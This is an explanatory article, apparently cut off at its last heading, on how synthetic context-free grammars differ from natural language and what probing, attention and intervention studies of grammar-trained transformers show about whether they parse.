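# Differences between synthetic context-free grammars and natural language, and what they mean for findings about how transformers parse

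## Context-free grammars and the argument from synthetic to natural language

A context-free grammar (CFG) is a set of rules that each rewrite one symbol as a sequence of symbols, regardless of what surrounds it. According to Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Context-Free Grammars and Constituency Parsing*, Noam Chomsky formalised the idea in 1956 and John Backus did so independently in 1959. CFGs still underlie many formal accounts of how words group into phrases. More recently, researchers have used them to study neural networks. They write an artificial grammar, generate text from it, and train a small transformer, the kind of network behind today's large language models, on that text alone. Then they look inside the network for signs of parsing, that is, of working out the phrase structure of a string.

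These studies report clean mechanisms, including phrase structure that a simple classifier can recover from the network's internal state. A network trained on books and web pages may work differently. Natural language is ambiguous in ways the artificial grammars are not, and its words and constructions vary enormously in frequency. Its phrases depend on context, its nesting is shallow, and its sentences belong to longer texts. It also has a few constructions that no CFG can generate. How much each difference matters depends on what parsing computes and what researchers infer from finding it.

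### A twelve-rule grammar of English

Manning and Schütze (1999), in *Probabilistic Context Free Grammars*, use a toy grammar that is small enough to work through by hand:

| Rule | Probability |
|---|---|
| S → NP VP | 1.0 |
| VP → V NP | 0.7 |
| VP → VP PP | 0.3 |
| PP → P NP | 1.0 |
| V → saw | 1.0 |
| P → with | 1.0 |
| NP → NP PP | 0.4 |
| NP → stars | 0.18 |
| NP → ears | 0.18 |
| NP → astronomers | 0.1 |
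| NP → telescopes | 0.1 |
| NP → saw | 0.04 |

The capitalised symbols are nonterminals, which stand for phrase types or word classes (sentence, noun phrase, verb phrase, prepositional phrase, verb, preposition) and never appear in a finished string. The words are terminals. Formally, a CFG consists of a set of nonterminals, a set of terminals, a set of rules and a start symbol, here S.

A context-free grammar generates a sentence by starting with S and replacing nonterminals until only words remain. For "astronomers saw stars", S becomes NP VP, the NP becomes "astronomers", the VP becomes V NP, and these become "saw" and "stars". A parse tree is a diagram of these replacements, with S at the top and the words at the bottom. Each nonterminal in the tree covers a span, which is a contiguous stretch of the string. The VP in this example covers "saw stars".

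Assigning a probability to each rule turns the grammar into a probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG). The probabilities of all rules with the same left-hand symbol add up to 1. The probability of a tree is the product of the probabilities of its rules, and the probability of a string is the sum of the probabilities of its trees. Manning and Schütze list three assumptions behind multiplying the rule probabilities: the probability of a subtree does not depend on its position in the string, the words outside it, or the nodes above it.

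A PCFG can also assign some of its probability to infinite trees. Manning and Schütze give the grammar S → rhubarb (1/3), S → S S (2/3), whose finite strings have a total probability of only one half. Many artificial grammars avoid this problem by fixing the depth of the tree.

### Parsing with a table

"Astronomers saw stars with ears" has two parse trees under the toy grammar, because "with ears" can modify either "stars" or "saw". A five-word sentence has only 14 possible trees with two branches at each node, so listing them all is feasible, but a 25-word sentence has about 1.3 trillion.

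Dynamic programming avoids the list by solving each short span once, storing the answers and combining them into answers for longer spans. The standard version for CFGs is the CKY algorithm, named after Cocke, Kasami and Younger. It requires a grammar in Chomsky normal form, in which every rule produces either two nonterminals or one word. Any CFG can be converted into an equivalent grammar in this form, and the toy grammar is already in it.

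The algorithm fills a table with entries of the form (i, A, j), meaning that words i to j can form a phrase of type A. One rule does all the combining:

If the table holds (i, B, k) and (k+1, C, j), and the grammar has a rule A → B C, the algorithm adds (i, A, j).

Here is the finished table for the example. Rows give the first word of a span and columns the last. The numbers are used a little later.

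| | astronomers (1) | saw (2) | stars (3) | with (4) | ears (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **astronomers (1)** | NP 0.1 | – | S 0.0126 | – | S 0.0015876 |
| **saw (2)** | | NP 0.04; V 1.0 | VP 0.126 | – | VP 0.015876 |
| **stars (3)** | | | NP 0.18 | – | NP 0.01296 |
| **with (4)** | | | | P 1.0 | PP 0.18 |
| **ears (5)** | | | | | NP 0.18 |

The word rules fill the diagonal first. "Saw" gets two entries because it can be a verb or the name of a tool. The two-word spans are next. "Saw stars" is a V followed by an NP, so the rule VP → V NP adds (2, VP, 3). Similarly, "with ears" gives (4, PP, 5). No rule combines "astronomers" with "saw", or "stars" with "with", so those cells stay empty. Among the three-word spans, "astronomers saw stars" gives (1, S, 3) and "stars with ears" gives (3, NP, 5).

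The two readings correspond to two ways of splitting the four-word span "saw stars with ears". Splitting it after "saw" yields V and NP, and splitting it after "stars" yields VP and PP. Both splits produce the same entry, (2, VP, 5), which the algorithm stores once. The last step joins "astronomers" to this entry and obtains (1, S, 5), which confirms that the string is a sentence of the language. This step does not depend on how many ways the verb phrase can be built.

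A string of n words has n(n+1)/2 spans, and a span of length m can be split in m−1 places. The total number of splits is (n³−n)/6, or 20 for five words and 2,600 for 25. The algorithm tries every rule at each split, so its running time grows with n³ times the number of rules, as Nowak and Cotterell (2023) prove in *A Fast Algorithm for Computing Prefix Probabilities*. This is far less computation than building trillions of trees separately, but more than one left-to-right pass over the string. A network that did the same work would also need to store the intermediate entries.

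### Inside and outside probabilities

The numbers in the table are inside probabilities. The inside probability α(i, A, j) is the total probability that A generates exactly words i to j. For a single word it is the probability of the word rule. For longer spans, the algorithm sums over every rule A → B C and every split point k from i to j−1:

α(i, A, j) = Σ P(A → B C) · α(i, B, k) · α(k+1, C, j)

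For "saw stars with ears", the split after "saw" contributes 0.7 × 1.0 × 0.01296 = 0.009072, and the split after "stars" contributes 0.3 × 0.126 × 0.18 = 0.006804. These add up to the table entry, 0.015876. The entry for S over the whole string, 0.0015876, is the probability of the sentence.

Inside probabilities take account only of what a phrase contains. The outside probability β(i, A, j) covers the rest: the total probability of generating all the words before i, then a phrase of type A, then all the words after j. The algorithm works these out from the top of the tree downwards. It sets β(1, S, n) to 1 and β to 0 for every other symbol over the whole string. A smaller phrase can be the right or the left half of a larger phrase of type B, so there are two sums:

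β(i, A, j) = Σ P(B → C A) · α(k, C, i−1) · β(k, B, j) + Σ P(B → A C) · α(j+1, C, k) · β(i, B, k)

In the first sum k runs over starting points before i, in the second over end points after j. (Manning and Schütze swap the letters α and β; the usage here is that of Collins, in *The Inside-Outside Algorithm*.)

Collins shows that the product α·β is the total probability of all trees containing a given phrase, because each such tree splits into the part inside the phrase and the part outside it. For example, the outside probability of the noun phrase "stars with ears" is the product of 0.1 for "astronomers", 0.7 for VP → V NP and 1.0 for "saw", which is 0.07. Multiplying this by the inside probability, 0.01296, gives 0.0009072. This is four sevenths of the probability of the sentence, so the grammar favours the reading in which the stars have ears.

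Other entries cannot be part of any parse of the full sentence. "Astronomers saw stars" is a valid S by itself, but no rule has S on its right-hand side, so its outside probability in the longer sentence is zero. "Saw" as a noun also has an outside probability of zero. These are cases of local ambiguity, in which part of the string has analyses that the whole string rules out. The attachment of "with ears" is a case of global ambiguity, because the full sentence allows more than one analysis.

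### From parsing to prediction

In ordinary training, a language model learns to predict tokens, the words or word pieces of its input, without being given parse trees. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Transformers*, call the transformer the standard architecture for large language models. A transformer represents each token as a vector of numbers and updates these vectors, called activations, layer by layer. Within a layer, attention moves information between positions by giving position i a weighted sum Σ a(i, j) · V e(j), where e(j) is the vector at position j, V is a learned matrix, and the weight a(i, j) depends on how well the vectors at i and j match. A further step then processes each position separately. In next-token training, the model predicts each token from the ones before it, and attention can reach only backwards. In masked-token training, used for Google's BERT, some tokens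 are hidden and the model predicts them from the words on both sides.

Both kinds of training penalise the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token. If p is the true distribution of the token given the visible context and q is the model's prediction, the average penalty equals the entropy of p plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p. The divergence is never negative and vanishes only when q equals p. No predictor can therefore do better than the true conditional probabilities, and on text from a PCFG the inside-outside algorithm computes them. For a hidden word at position i:

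P(word w at i | all other words) ∝ Σ P(A → w) · β(i, A, i)

The sum runs over nonterminals A. The outside probabilities do not depend on the hidden word, so the algorithm can compute them without it. It follows that the inside-outside algorithm reaches the lowest possible masked-token loss on PCFG data, which is a theorem in *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* (Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2023). *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) uses the same calculation for the last token of a string of known length.

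Because a sentence may continue in infinitely many ways, ordinary next-token prediction also requires the prefix probability, which is the total probability of all strings that begin with the given words. The probability of a candidate next word is the prefix probability of the words so far followed by the candidate, divided by the prefix probability of the words so far. Nowak and Cotterell describe how to compute prefix probabilities from the inside table, again in time cubic in the length of the string.

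Next-token prediction and masked prediction can give quite different answers at the same position. After "astronomers saw stars", the toy grammar gives "with" a probability of 0.58 and the end of the sentence 0.42, so no next-token model can average a loss below about 0.68 nats there. A masked model whose input also includes "ears" on the right can give "with" a probability of 1.

The theorem only concerns a network's outputs. A network could match the optimal probabilities by some other computation, and one that falls slightly short of them might be doing something else entirely. The toy grammar shows how easily this could happen. Its sentences all consist of a noun, any number of "with" phrases, the verb "saw", another noun and any number of further "with" phrases. A device that stores only the class of the last word and whether the verb has appeared can always determine which words may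 follow without building a tree, although it would get their exact probabilities wrong.

### What a probe can show

To find out what a network computes, researchers often train a linear probe, a linear classifier that predicts some property of the text from the network's activations, such as the type of phrase that ends at a token. If the probe succeeds on new strings, the activations contain the property in an easily readable form. Zhao and colleagues add that a good probe should do badly on word vectors that don't yet include any context, since otherwise it may only have learned which words tend to go with which structures.

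A successful probe does not show that the network uses the information the probe reads. Showing that requires an intervention, such as changing the activations and checking whether the predictions change accordingly. It can also be unclear which property the probe has detected, because meaning and syntax are correlated in natural text. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Maudslay and Cotterell, who ran probes on sentences that were grammatical but meaningless. The probes performed significantly worse, which suggests that they had partly relied on meaning when they appeared to detect syntax.

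### Why researchers build artificial grammars

That confusion is one reason to use a PCFG, whose strings have syntax but no meaning that a probe could use. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) give a more general reason in *Physics of Language Models*. Claiming that a network solves a task in a certain way requires a known algorithm to compare it with, and there is none for most of what language models do. There is a textbook algorithm for CFGs, and a hard enough grammar is difficult to handle without it. The experimenter also knows the correct tree for every string.

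Researchers can also control how difficult a synthetic grammar is to learn. Allen-Zhu and Li rejected as too easy a grammar derived from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences with parse trees that linguists corrected by hand. The grammar's strings averaged 28 tokens, its phrases were easy to identify from local cues, and a network with about 100,000 parameters could learn it. They instead built grammars with few symbols and heavily overlapping rules, whose strings can be as long as 729 tokens. They estimate that the hardest of these generates more than 10⁸⁰ strings, far too many for a model to memorise.

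In Parley's grammars, each symbol rewrites as two or three symbols from the level below, and the rules are a random selection from all possible pairs and triples. A parameter f sets the fraction of pairs and triples that are grammatical. The higher f is, the more often a sequence looks like a phrase by accident. Because the rules are random, Parley can calculate in advance the loss a network should reach if it uses only the last two or three tokens, and the loss it should reach once it uses deeper levels of the tree, which nobody can do for English.

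### The argument in four premises

Suppose, then, that a grammar-trained transformer, one trained from scratch only on strings from an artificial grammar, turns out to contain some mechanism M. To conclude that a pretrained language model, one trained on large amounts of natural text, contains M as well, one has to assume four things:

1. The grammar-trained model really uses M.
2. It learned M because its training data had some property P.
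3. Natural text has P to a similar degree.
4. Natural text offers no cheaper route to the same predictions.

For example, if M is dynamic programming, P might be local ambiguity too severe for any quick left-to-right procedure to resolve. If any premise fails, the argument no longer gives a reason to expect M in language models, though they might still have it. Evidence for M would then have to come from studying the language models themselves.

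Theory restricts which parsing algorithms a transformer could be using. Zhao and colleagues construct a transformer that runs the inside-outside algorithm exactly, with one attention head per nonterminal and about two layers per word of the longest sentence. For a grammar from the Penn Treebank, that means 1,600 heads in each layer, where BERT has 12. Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context-free Recognition with Transformers* that, under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can recognise every context-free language at unlimited length, however many heads it has. In their construction for the general case, the number of times some layers repeat grows with log n, where n is the input length, and the number of added blank tokens grows with n⁶. For unambiguous grammars, n³ blank tokens are enough, but the layers repeat somewhat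 more. A network of ordinary size that "does dynamic programming" must therefore be running an approximation, or a version that works only up to a certain length or for a certain kind of grammar. An approximation that works for one artificial grammar may not work for English.

The claim that P caused M is the easiest to test, because an experimenter can change one property of the grammar, retrain the network and see whether M disappears. Finding M in a network trained on a single grammar does not show what caused it. The optimality theorem explains why M would help on any PCFG data, but on data as simple as the toy grammar's, a network could do nearly as well without it.

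Some differences between the artificial data and natural text are deliberate. Allen-Zhu and Li choose among the rules for a symbol with equal probability. They leave out very rare rules because these make the grammar harder to learn and the network harder to interpret, and they expect their results to extend to unequal probabilities only if the imbalance is not heavy. English also breaks the independence assumptions of a plain PCFG. *Statistical Constituency Parsing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) cites a corpus of telephone conversations in which 91% of subjects were pronouns, compared with 34% of objects. A PCFG with a single NP symbol has to give pronouns the same probability in both positions.

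The hardest premise to support is that natural text offers no easier way to predict the next word than parsing. In an artificial grammar with three terminal symbols, neighbouring tokens reveal little about each other and the tree is most of what there is to learn, whereas English words reveal a great deal about each other. Manning and Schütze report that in practice a PCFG predicts English worse than an n-gram model, because the n-gram model uses the particular word or few words that came just before and the PCFG does not. A network trained on English could lower its loss a long way, though not all the way, through word associations before phrase structure began to help. Jurafsky and Martin discuss a sentence that begins "the contract ended with a loss of 7 cents after trading". A model that looks only two words back must predict "after" from "7 cents", while the useful clues, "contract"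 and "ended", come much earlier. A parser could find them through the structure of the sentence, but a transformer's attention can also reach them directly, without a tree.

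## What transformers trained on synthetic grammars learn to do

The fullest evidence on whether transformers trained on synthetic grammars learn to parse comes from Allen-Zhu and Li, whose experiments first appeared in 2023 and, in revised form, in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. They trained networks the size of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, on hard artificial grammars. They tested whether the networks could complete strings, then looked for traces of a parsing algorithm in the activations and attention.

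### The cfg3 grammars

Most of the experiments use a family of seven grammars called cfg3. Each has seven levels of symbols, with the root at level 1 and the terminals (the tokens of the finished string) at level 7. Every rule rewrites a symbol as two or three symbols from the next level down, and all the rules for a symbol are equally likely. In the five hard grammars, each level below the root has only three symbols. The table gives some rules from one of these five, with slashes between the alternatives.

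| Level | Symbols | Some of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | root | root → 20 21 / 20 19 21 / 21 19 19 / 20 20 |
| 2 | 19, 20, 21 | 19 → 18 16 18 / 17 18 / 18 18 |
| 3 | 16, 17, 18 | 16 → 15 15 / 13 15 13 / 14 13 / 14 14 |
| 4 | 13, 14, 15 | 14 → 10 12 / 12 10 12 / 12 11 / 10 12 12 |
| 5 | 10, 11, 12 | 12 → 7 9 7 / 9 8 / 8 8 9 |
| 6 | 7, 8, 9 | 8 → 3 1 1 / 1 2 / 3 3 1; 9 → 1 2 1 / 3 3 / 1 1 |
| 7 | 1, 2, 3 | none (these are the tokens) |

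Symbol 12, for example, can become 9 8. Symbol 9 can become 3 3 and symbol 8 can become 1 2, so one phrase of type 12 is 3 3 1 2. A sample string from this grammar has about 350 tokens and begins 33221312331211312321132231231211121321.

With so few tokens, the same short sequence can arise in many ways. The tokens 3 3 1 1 might begin with an 8 (3 3 1) or be two 9s in a row (3 3 and 1 1). Only later tokens can show which, and until then the type of the larger phrase is uncertain too. This ambiguity is only local, and a complete string nearly always has a single parse. The probing experiments depend on this, because there must be one correct answer for a probe to predict. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore ran no probes on the globally ambiguous grammars they also built.

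The hard grammars differ from one another mainly in the number of rules per symbol. In the easiest of them, cfg3b, each symbol has two rules, and no rule puts the same symbol twice in a row. In the hardest, cfg3f, each symbol has three or four rules, and rules can repeat a symbol consecutively. Half of the strings from cfg3f are longer than 247 tokens. The two easy grammars have up to 81 symbols at a level, so a short sequence is usually enough to identify its parent symbol.

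In these grammars, no symbol occurs at more than one level. A phrase can therefore never contain another phrase of its own type, and every token sits exactly six steps below the root. This limits the length of the strings, so each grammar's language is finite, and a very large finite-state machine could in principle recognise it. The grammars test whether a network can resolve ambiguity over long distances, but they do not test recursion, which is the usual reason for using a context-free grammar.

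### Training and completing strings

The basic network, which Allen-Zhu and Li call GPT, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, vectors of 768 numbers and 86 million parameters. It learns a vector for each absolute position in the input. Two variants instead make attention depend on the distance between tokens, one through relative attention and the other through rotary embeddings, a method common in later language models. Allen-Zhu and Li trained all three to predict the next token for 100,000 steps on windows of 512 tokens, a total of 4.9 billion tokens. All the training text was freshly generated, so the networks almost never saw the same string twice. For comparison, they also trained DeBERTa, a modern relative of BERT, at the same size to predict masked tokens. They ran each configuration only once, so it is unclear how much a network would differ with another random initialization.

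Each network generated a string from nothing or continued the first 50 tokens of a new one, and a dynamic program then checked whether the complete string belonged to the grammar. This test is strict because one wrong token among hundreds makes the whole string ungrammatical. The networks passed most of the time, but the original GPT did worse than the rotary and relative variants on the hardest grammars. On cfg3f, its next-token probabilities diverged from the true ones by an average of 0.00455 per token, compared with 0.00060 for the rotary variant and 0.00043 for the relative one.

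The networks were also not repeating memorised strings. Allen-Zhu and Li compared the structure of 20,000 generated strings at level 5 and found no duplicates, which implies at least about 4 × 10⁸ distinct structures, more than the number of parameters.

When Allen-Zhu and Li randomly replaced about 15% of the tokens in a prefix, networks trained on clean strings produced a valid continuation of the original prefix only about 30% of the time. Adding corrupted strings to the training data raised this rate to between 60% and 82%, depending on the kind of corruption. Natural text always contains some mistakes, so networks trained on it are exposed to errors without anyone adding them.

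### Reading the tree from the activations

Good completions show that a network has learned the language, and the probes test whether it also represents the tree. Each token has one ancestor at every level. In the phrase 3 3 1 2 above, the last token has an 8 above it at level 6 and a 12 at level 5. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a linear probe to predict all of these ancestors from the activations of the last layer. For token i, the probe computes

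G(i) = Σ w(r, i, k) · f(r, E(k))

where E(k) is the activation vector at position k, each f(r, ·) is a linear function, and the sum runs over all positions k and over 16 such functions r. The weights w depend only on the positions i and k, never on the tokens, so the probe stays linear in the activations. It can gather information from anywhere in the string, but it cannot decide where to look on the basis of what the string contains.

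The accuracies on cfg3f, in per cent, were as follows. Level 6 is closest to the tokens and level 2 to the root.

| Network | Level 6 | Level 5 | Level 4 | Level 3 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, absolute positions | 100 | 97.6 | 94.3 | 88.4 | 85.9 |
| GPT, relative attention | 100 | 97.5 | 94.8 | 92.9 | 93.5 |
| GPT, rotary embeddings | 100 | 97.7 | 95.2 | 93.3 | 94.2 |
| DeBERTa | 100 | 99.6 | 96.3 | 84.0 | 77.5 |
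| Untrained GPT | 71.3 | 49.9 | 44.6 | 59.1 | 68.6 |

The last row, for a probe on an untrained network, is the baseline for the others. This probe already gets 68.6% at level 2, probably because position alone is a good clue near the root. Three of the four root rules in the earlier table begin with symbol 20, so a probe that always guesses 20 for the first few tokens will be right three times out of four. The relative variant's 93.5% at level 2 is therefore a gain of about 25 points over the untrained network. At level 4 the gain is 50 points, even though the variant's accuracy is similar at both levels.

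The table also compares decoder-only networks such as GPT, whose attention reaches only backwards, with encoder-only networks such as DeBERTa, whose attention reaches both ways. DeBERTa does better than any of the GPT networks at levels 5 and 4, but clearly worse at levels 3 and 2. It reaches at least 99% at every level on five of the seven cfg3 grammars, so it has trouble only at the upper levels of the two hardest. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a masked token can usually be worked out by matching patterns in the 20 or so tokens around it, so training does little to make the network learn the top of the tree. The inside-outside algorithm would still give the lowest loss, but a network might get nearly all of the available improvement from nearby tokens.

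A second probe predicted whether a token is the last one of a phrase at a given level. For level 5 of cfg3f, the original GPT scored 98.3% and the untrained network 85.6%. For level 2, the scores were 99.7% and 99.4%. Hardly any tokens end a phrase that large, so a probe can score well by always predicting no, and the results for the upper levels therefore provide very little evidence of what the model learned.

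### Where and when the structure appears

Allen-Zhu and Li tested where a network stores this information by restricting the probe to the activations at position i, or at i and its two neighbours. The restricted probe could still identify a phrase at its last token, except at the upper levels in DeBERTa.

Part of the reason these networks store information about a phrase at its end is that GPT attention reaches only backwards. The network cannot see the whole phrase until its last token, and sometimes needs another token or two to confirm that the phrase has ended. At the start of a phrase, the available tokens may not determine its type. Parley probes only at phrase ends for this reason, and recovers the symbols there from networks trained on very different, randomly drawn grammars. A network could also collect the information at a later token, so backward attention does not require storage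 at the phrase's end. Still, if a language model also stores information there, the direction of attention may explain it as well as any similarity between English and cfg3.

The grammar levels nearest the tokens become readable first during training. After 2,500 steps, the probe recovered symbols from the original GPT with 99.5% accuracy at level 6 and 84.2% at level 5, but only 68.7% at level 2, no better than from an untrained network. By 25,000 steps, accuracy had reached 90.6% at level 4 but only 74.4% at level 2. Once the network is trained, symbols nearer the root similarly become readable only in later layers.

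The network learned the leaves first, but its accuracy at the lower levels kept rising while it learned the upper ones. *Unraveling Syntax*, a 2026 study of how transformers learn the parts of a grammar, gives a reason to expect this overlap. It proves that the training loss splits into separate losses for a grammar's subgrammars, which are smaller grammars that generate pieces of its strings. In the study's experiments, small transformers learned the subgrammars in parallel, whereas children master simple structures first.

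### Attention between phrase ends

In these networks attention depends mostly on distance. Some heads concentrate on the last few tokens and others look much further back, whatever the tokens are. This could easily mislead an observer, because phrase ends also tend to lie at typical distances from one another. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore took the weight A(j→i) with which token j attends to an earlier token i, and subtracted the average weight that the same head gives to tokens at the same distance:

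B(j→i) = A(j→i) − average of A over all pairs of tokens j − i apart

A positive B means that token i receives more attention from token j than the distance between them alone would predict. On average, B peaks when i is the last token of a phrase and falls quickly on either side. It is higher still when j also ends a phrase, and highest when no other phrase end of the relevant level lies between them. Different layers and heads show the effect for different levels of the tree.

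This finding is called boundary attention. It is a statistical tendency that remains after removing the larger influence of distance. The measurements are averaged over many strings, and some are also averaged over heads and layers. A typical token at a phrase end still spreads much of its attention elsewhere.

### The argument for dynamic programming

We would expect boundary attention from a network that combined stored phrases as a parsing table does. Suppose the phrase 3 3 1 2 occupies tokens 1 to 4. To record a 12 over this span, the CKY algorithm needs a 9 over tokens 1 to 2 and an 8 over tokens 3 to 4. If the network keeps information about each phrase at its last token, the 9 is at token 2 and the 8 is at token 4. To combine them at token 4, the network has to attend from token 4 to token 2, and these are adjacent phrase ends.

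Generating text requires a second calculation, which keeps track of the symbols that may come next. If a 12 may begin at token 1, and tokens 1 and 2 form a 9, then the rule 12 → 9 8 allows an 8 to begin at token 3. What may follow a phrase depends on what was allowed where the phrase began. At the phrase's last token, the network must look this up at the nearest earlier phrase end, which can belong to a different level of the tree. The networks also favour these links. Calculating how probable each next symbol is, rather than only whether it is allowed, requires the same lookups.

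Allen-Zhu and Li concede that they cannot say which version of dynamic programming a network runs, because the entries of a table can be computed in a vast number of orders and a three-symbol rule can be split into two-symbol steps in many ways. They therefore looked for two things that all versions share, the entries that belong to the correct tree (the "backbone") and the lookups that combine them. They found both and take this as evidence that the networks "largely mimic" dynamic programming.

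The backbone, however, leaves out the candidates in a parsing table that the context later rules out, like "astronomers saw stars" as a complete sentence in the toy example. The probes tested only for symbols on the correct tree, so they could not show whether the networks stored any of these rejected candidates. A network that found the right phrases without ever representing the wrong ones would have produced the same results.

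Some later descriptions are less careful. In the 2025 abstract, Allen-Zhu and Li write that attention patterns "align closely" with the flow of information in dynamic programming. Jerad and colleagues cite the work as showing that transformers simulate a dynamic program over entries made up of a start, a symbol and an end, a claim less well supported by the experiments.

### Belief propagation on fixed trees

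A network is easier to compare with a specific algorithm when the shape of the tree never changes. In *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024) generated sequences of 16 tokens from binary trees with four levels of branching. All levels shared the same four symbols, and the rules had unequal probabilities. Each pair of symbols had at most one possible parent, so a complete sequence always determined its tree.

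When the shape of the tree is known, the inside-outside algorithm reduces to belief propagation, a simpler procedure. Messages travel up the tree with the probabilities of each node's possible symbols, given the tokens below it. Other messages then travel down with information from the rest of the tree. When one token is missing, the message that reaches its position gives the exact probability of each candidate token.

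Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained four-layer, encoder-only transformers to fill in one missing token. With enough training data, the transformers' probabilities closely matched those from belief propagation. The two sets of probabilities remained strongly correlated, though with more scatter, even on uniformly random sequences unlike anything in training.

In a further test, Garnier-Brun and colleagues removed some of the trees' structure. They drew the symbols at a chosen level independently of one another given the root, then generated the data below that level as usual, so strong correlations survived only within blocks of tokens. A network trained on full trees was no longer optimal on this data, but its accuracy matched that of belief propagation run with the same mistaken assumption of a full tree. The researchers take this as evidence that the network carries out an approximation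 of belief propagation. The result is better evidence than a good score on familiar data, which many different methods could achieve, because few of them would lose accuracy to the same degree on the altered data.

Measurements inside the networks are also consistent with belief propagation, which combines larger and larger parts of the tree as it moves up. Tokens attended mainly to their immediate neighbours in the first layer and to increasingly large blocks in later layers. A small nonlinear classifier trained on a layer's activations could identify a token's ancestors up to about the corresponding level, but did worse above it. During training, the networks used short-range correlations first and longer ones later, another case of learning from the leaves upwards.

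When the experimenters removed the upper levels of the hierarchy from the data, the larger blocks disappeared from the attention maps, and when no hierarchy was left, attention was almost uniform. This supports the second premise of the argument from synthetic to natural language, that a particular property of the data produced the mechanism. Allen-Zhu and Li's comparison of grammars supports it less directly because their grammars differ in several ways at once.

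Even here the match with the algorithm is incomplete. Belief propagation on these trees takes eight steps, four up and four down, but the networks had only four layers. Garnier-Brun and colleagues hand-designed a transformer that does the whole calculation in four layers by storing extra intermediate values and computing the downward messages during the upward pass. They offer it as proof that a four-layer solution exists, and say it is not an exact explanation of what the trained networks do.

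These results show that encoder-only networks trained on masked tokens can use a whole tree when it has 16 tokens and a fixed shape. DeBERTa was trained on strings of around 250 tokens with varied branching, and its weakness near the root may be due more to those differences than to masked training itself.

### Different attention for the same task

*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) examines how much an attention pattern can reveal about the algorithm behind it. It uses one of the simplest context-free languages, strings of correctly nested brackets, in which [()] is correct and ([)] is not. The textbook method for processing these strings keeps a stack, a list of the brackets still open. Each opening bracket goes on top of the stack and comes off when its partner arrives, so the top item always shows which closing bracket may come next.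 The natural counterpart in a transformer is an attention head that attends to the most recent unmatched opening bracket, and earlier researchers had reported such heads.

Wen and colleagues prove that a network can do without such a head. They consider a transformer with two layers, the first of which supplies the type and nesting depth of each bracket. A matched pair makes no difference to what may follow it, so a network that predicts perfectly at every length has to ignore the pair, however many pairs of this kind someone inserts. The two contributions to the attention sum must therefore cancel. Apart from a normalisation step, the condition is

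exp(s(open)) · V e(open) + exp(s(close)) · V e(close) = 0

where s is the attention score that a bracket receives and V e is the vector that attention passes on from it. Plenty of attention patterns satisfy this. If all the scores are equal, it is enough for the two vectors to be opposites. The matched pairs then drop out of the sum, leaving the brackets that are still open, and the part of the layer that follows attention can read off the type of the deepest one. It follows that a transformer whose attention is completely uniform can generate bracket strings of any length, up to a fixed depth of nesting. Its attention maps would contain no trace of the brackets.

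Networks trained on the same bracket-matching task can develop very different attention patterns. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer networks with a single head on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two types of bracket and at most four levels of nesting. All of the networks chose the correct closing bracket at least 97% of the time, but most did not have the stack pattern. Across 40 random starts, the average squared difference between two networks' attention maps on the same input was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for maps filled with random numbers. Fixing the first layer to give only bracket type and depth reduced the difference to 0.24, so a more constrained design led to more similar solutions. The ordinary networks were also far from perfectly accurate on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, so they had not learned the general method for matching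 brackets, regardless of their attention patterns.

This is a real difficulty for Allen-Zhu and Li's conclusions. Their evidence goes beyond a single attention map, since attention tends towards phrase ends across several grammars and in more than one type of network. But they trained each configuration only once, so they cannot say how stable this tendency is, and their own control networks, whose attention depends only on position, learned the grammars well without any boundary attention. Boundary attention may be just one way to move the necessary information, which these networks happened to use. Wen and colleagues leave open the possibility that interpretable patterns emerge in training, but conclude that one cannot count on finding them.

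### From reading a symbol to using it

The probing results are less vulnerable to this objection. Wen and colleagues criticise methods that examine one component of a network in isolation, such as a head or a weight matrix, whereas a probe on the last layer reads the combined output of all the layers. Two networks with unrelated attention maps could hold the same intermediate results at the same phrase ends. The three GPT variants handle position differently, yet the probe recovered the lower levels of the tree about equally well from each. The probes thus support the claim that grammar-trained transformers represent phrase structure, even if the attention maps cannot establish how they compute it.

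Allen-Zhu and Li did not alter the activations to test whether the networks use what they represent. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) tried this kind of intervention in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, on small transformers trained on three grammars: nested brackets, arithmetic expressions and a fragment of English. To find features to alter, they used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), auxiliary networks that express each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a larger set.

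Some of the features followed the grammar closely. One was active only at adjectives, and another only when an arithmetic expression needed exactly one more part to be complete. If the network relied on the second feature, forcing it to a high value should have made the network stop after one more part. Instead, strings that needed four or eight more parts still got that many, whatever value the experimenters chose. Forcing the adjective feature up or down made practically no difference to how many of the output's words were adjectives or to whether the output was grammatical.

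The networks must still have represented information about grammatical categories in some form, because they produced valid strings more than 99% of the time. The features may have been by-products, or copies of information that the networks used from elsewhere in the activations. When Menon and colleagues changed the autoencoder's training to reward features that affect the output, they often found features that were interpretable and affected the output. A linear probe can also pick out a by-product. There is therefore strong evidence that grammar-trained networks contain a readable tree, but still only indirect evidence that their predictions depend on it.

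### Six findings to look for elsewhere

These results give a set of specific things to look for in networks trained on more realistic data:

- Decodable structure: a linear probe can recover the symbols of the parse tree from the activations.
- Storage at span ends: in networks that read from left to right, the type of a phrase is readable at or next to its last token.
- Boundary attention: tokens at phrase ends attend to the nearest earlier phrase ends more than distance alone would predict.
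- Resemblance to dynamic programming: the stored symbols and the attention between them fit an algorithm that builds long phrases from shorter ones.
- Leaves-first learning: the smallest phrases become readable early in training and the largest ones late.
- The encoder disadvantage: on long and highly ambiguous strings, networks trained on masked tokens represent the top of the tree less well than networks trained to predict the next token.

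## Ambiguity that only meaning can resolve

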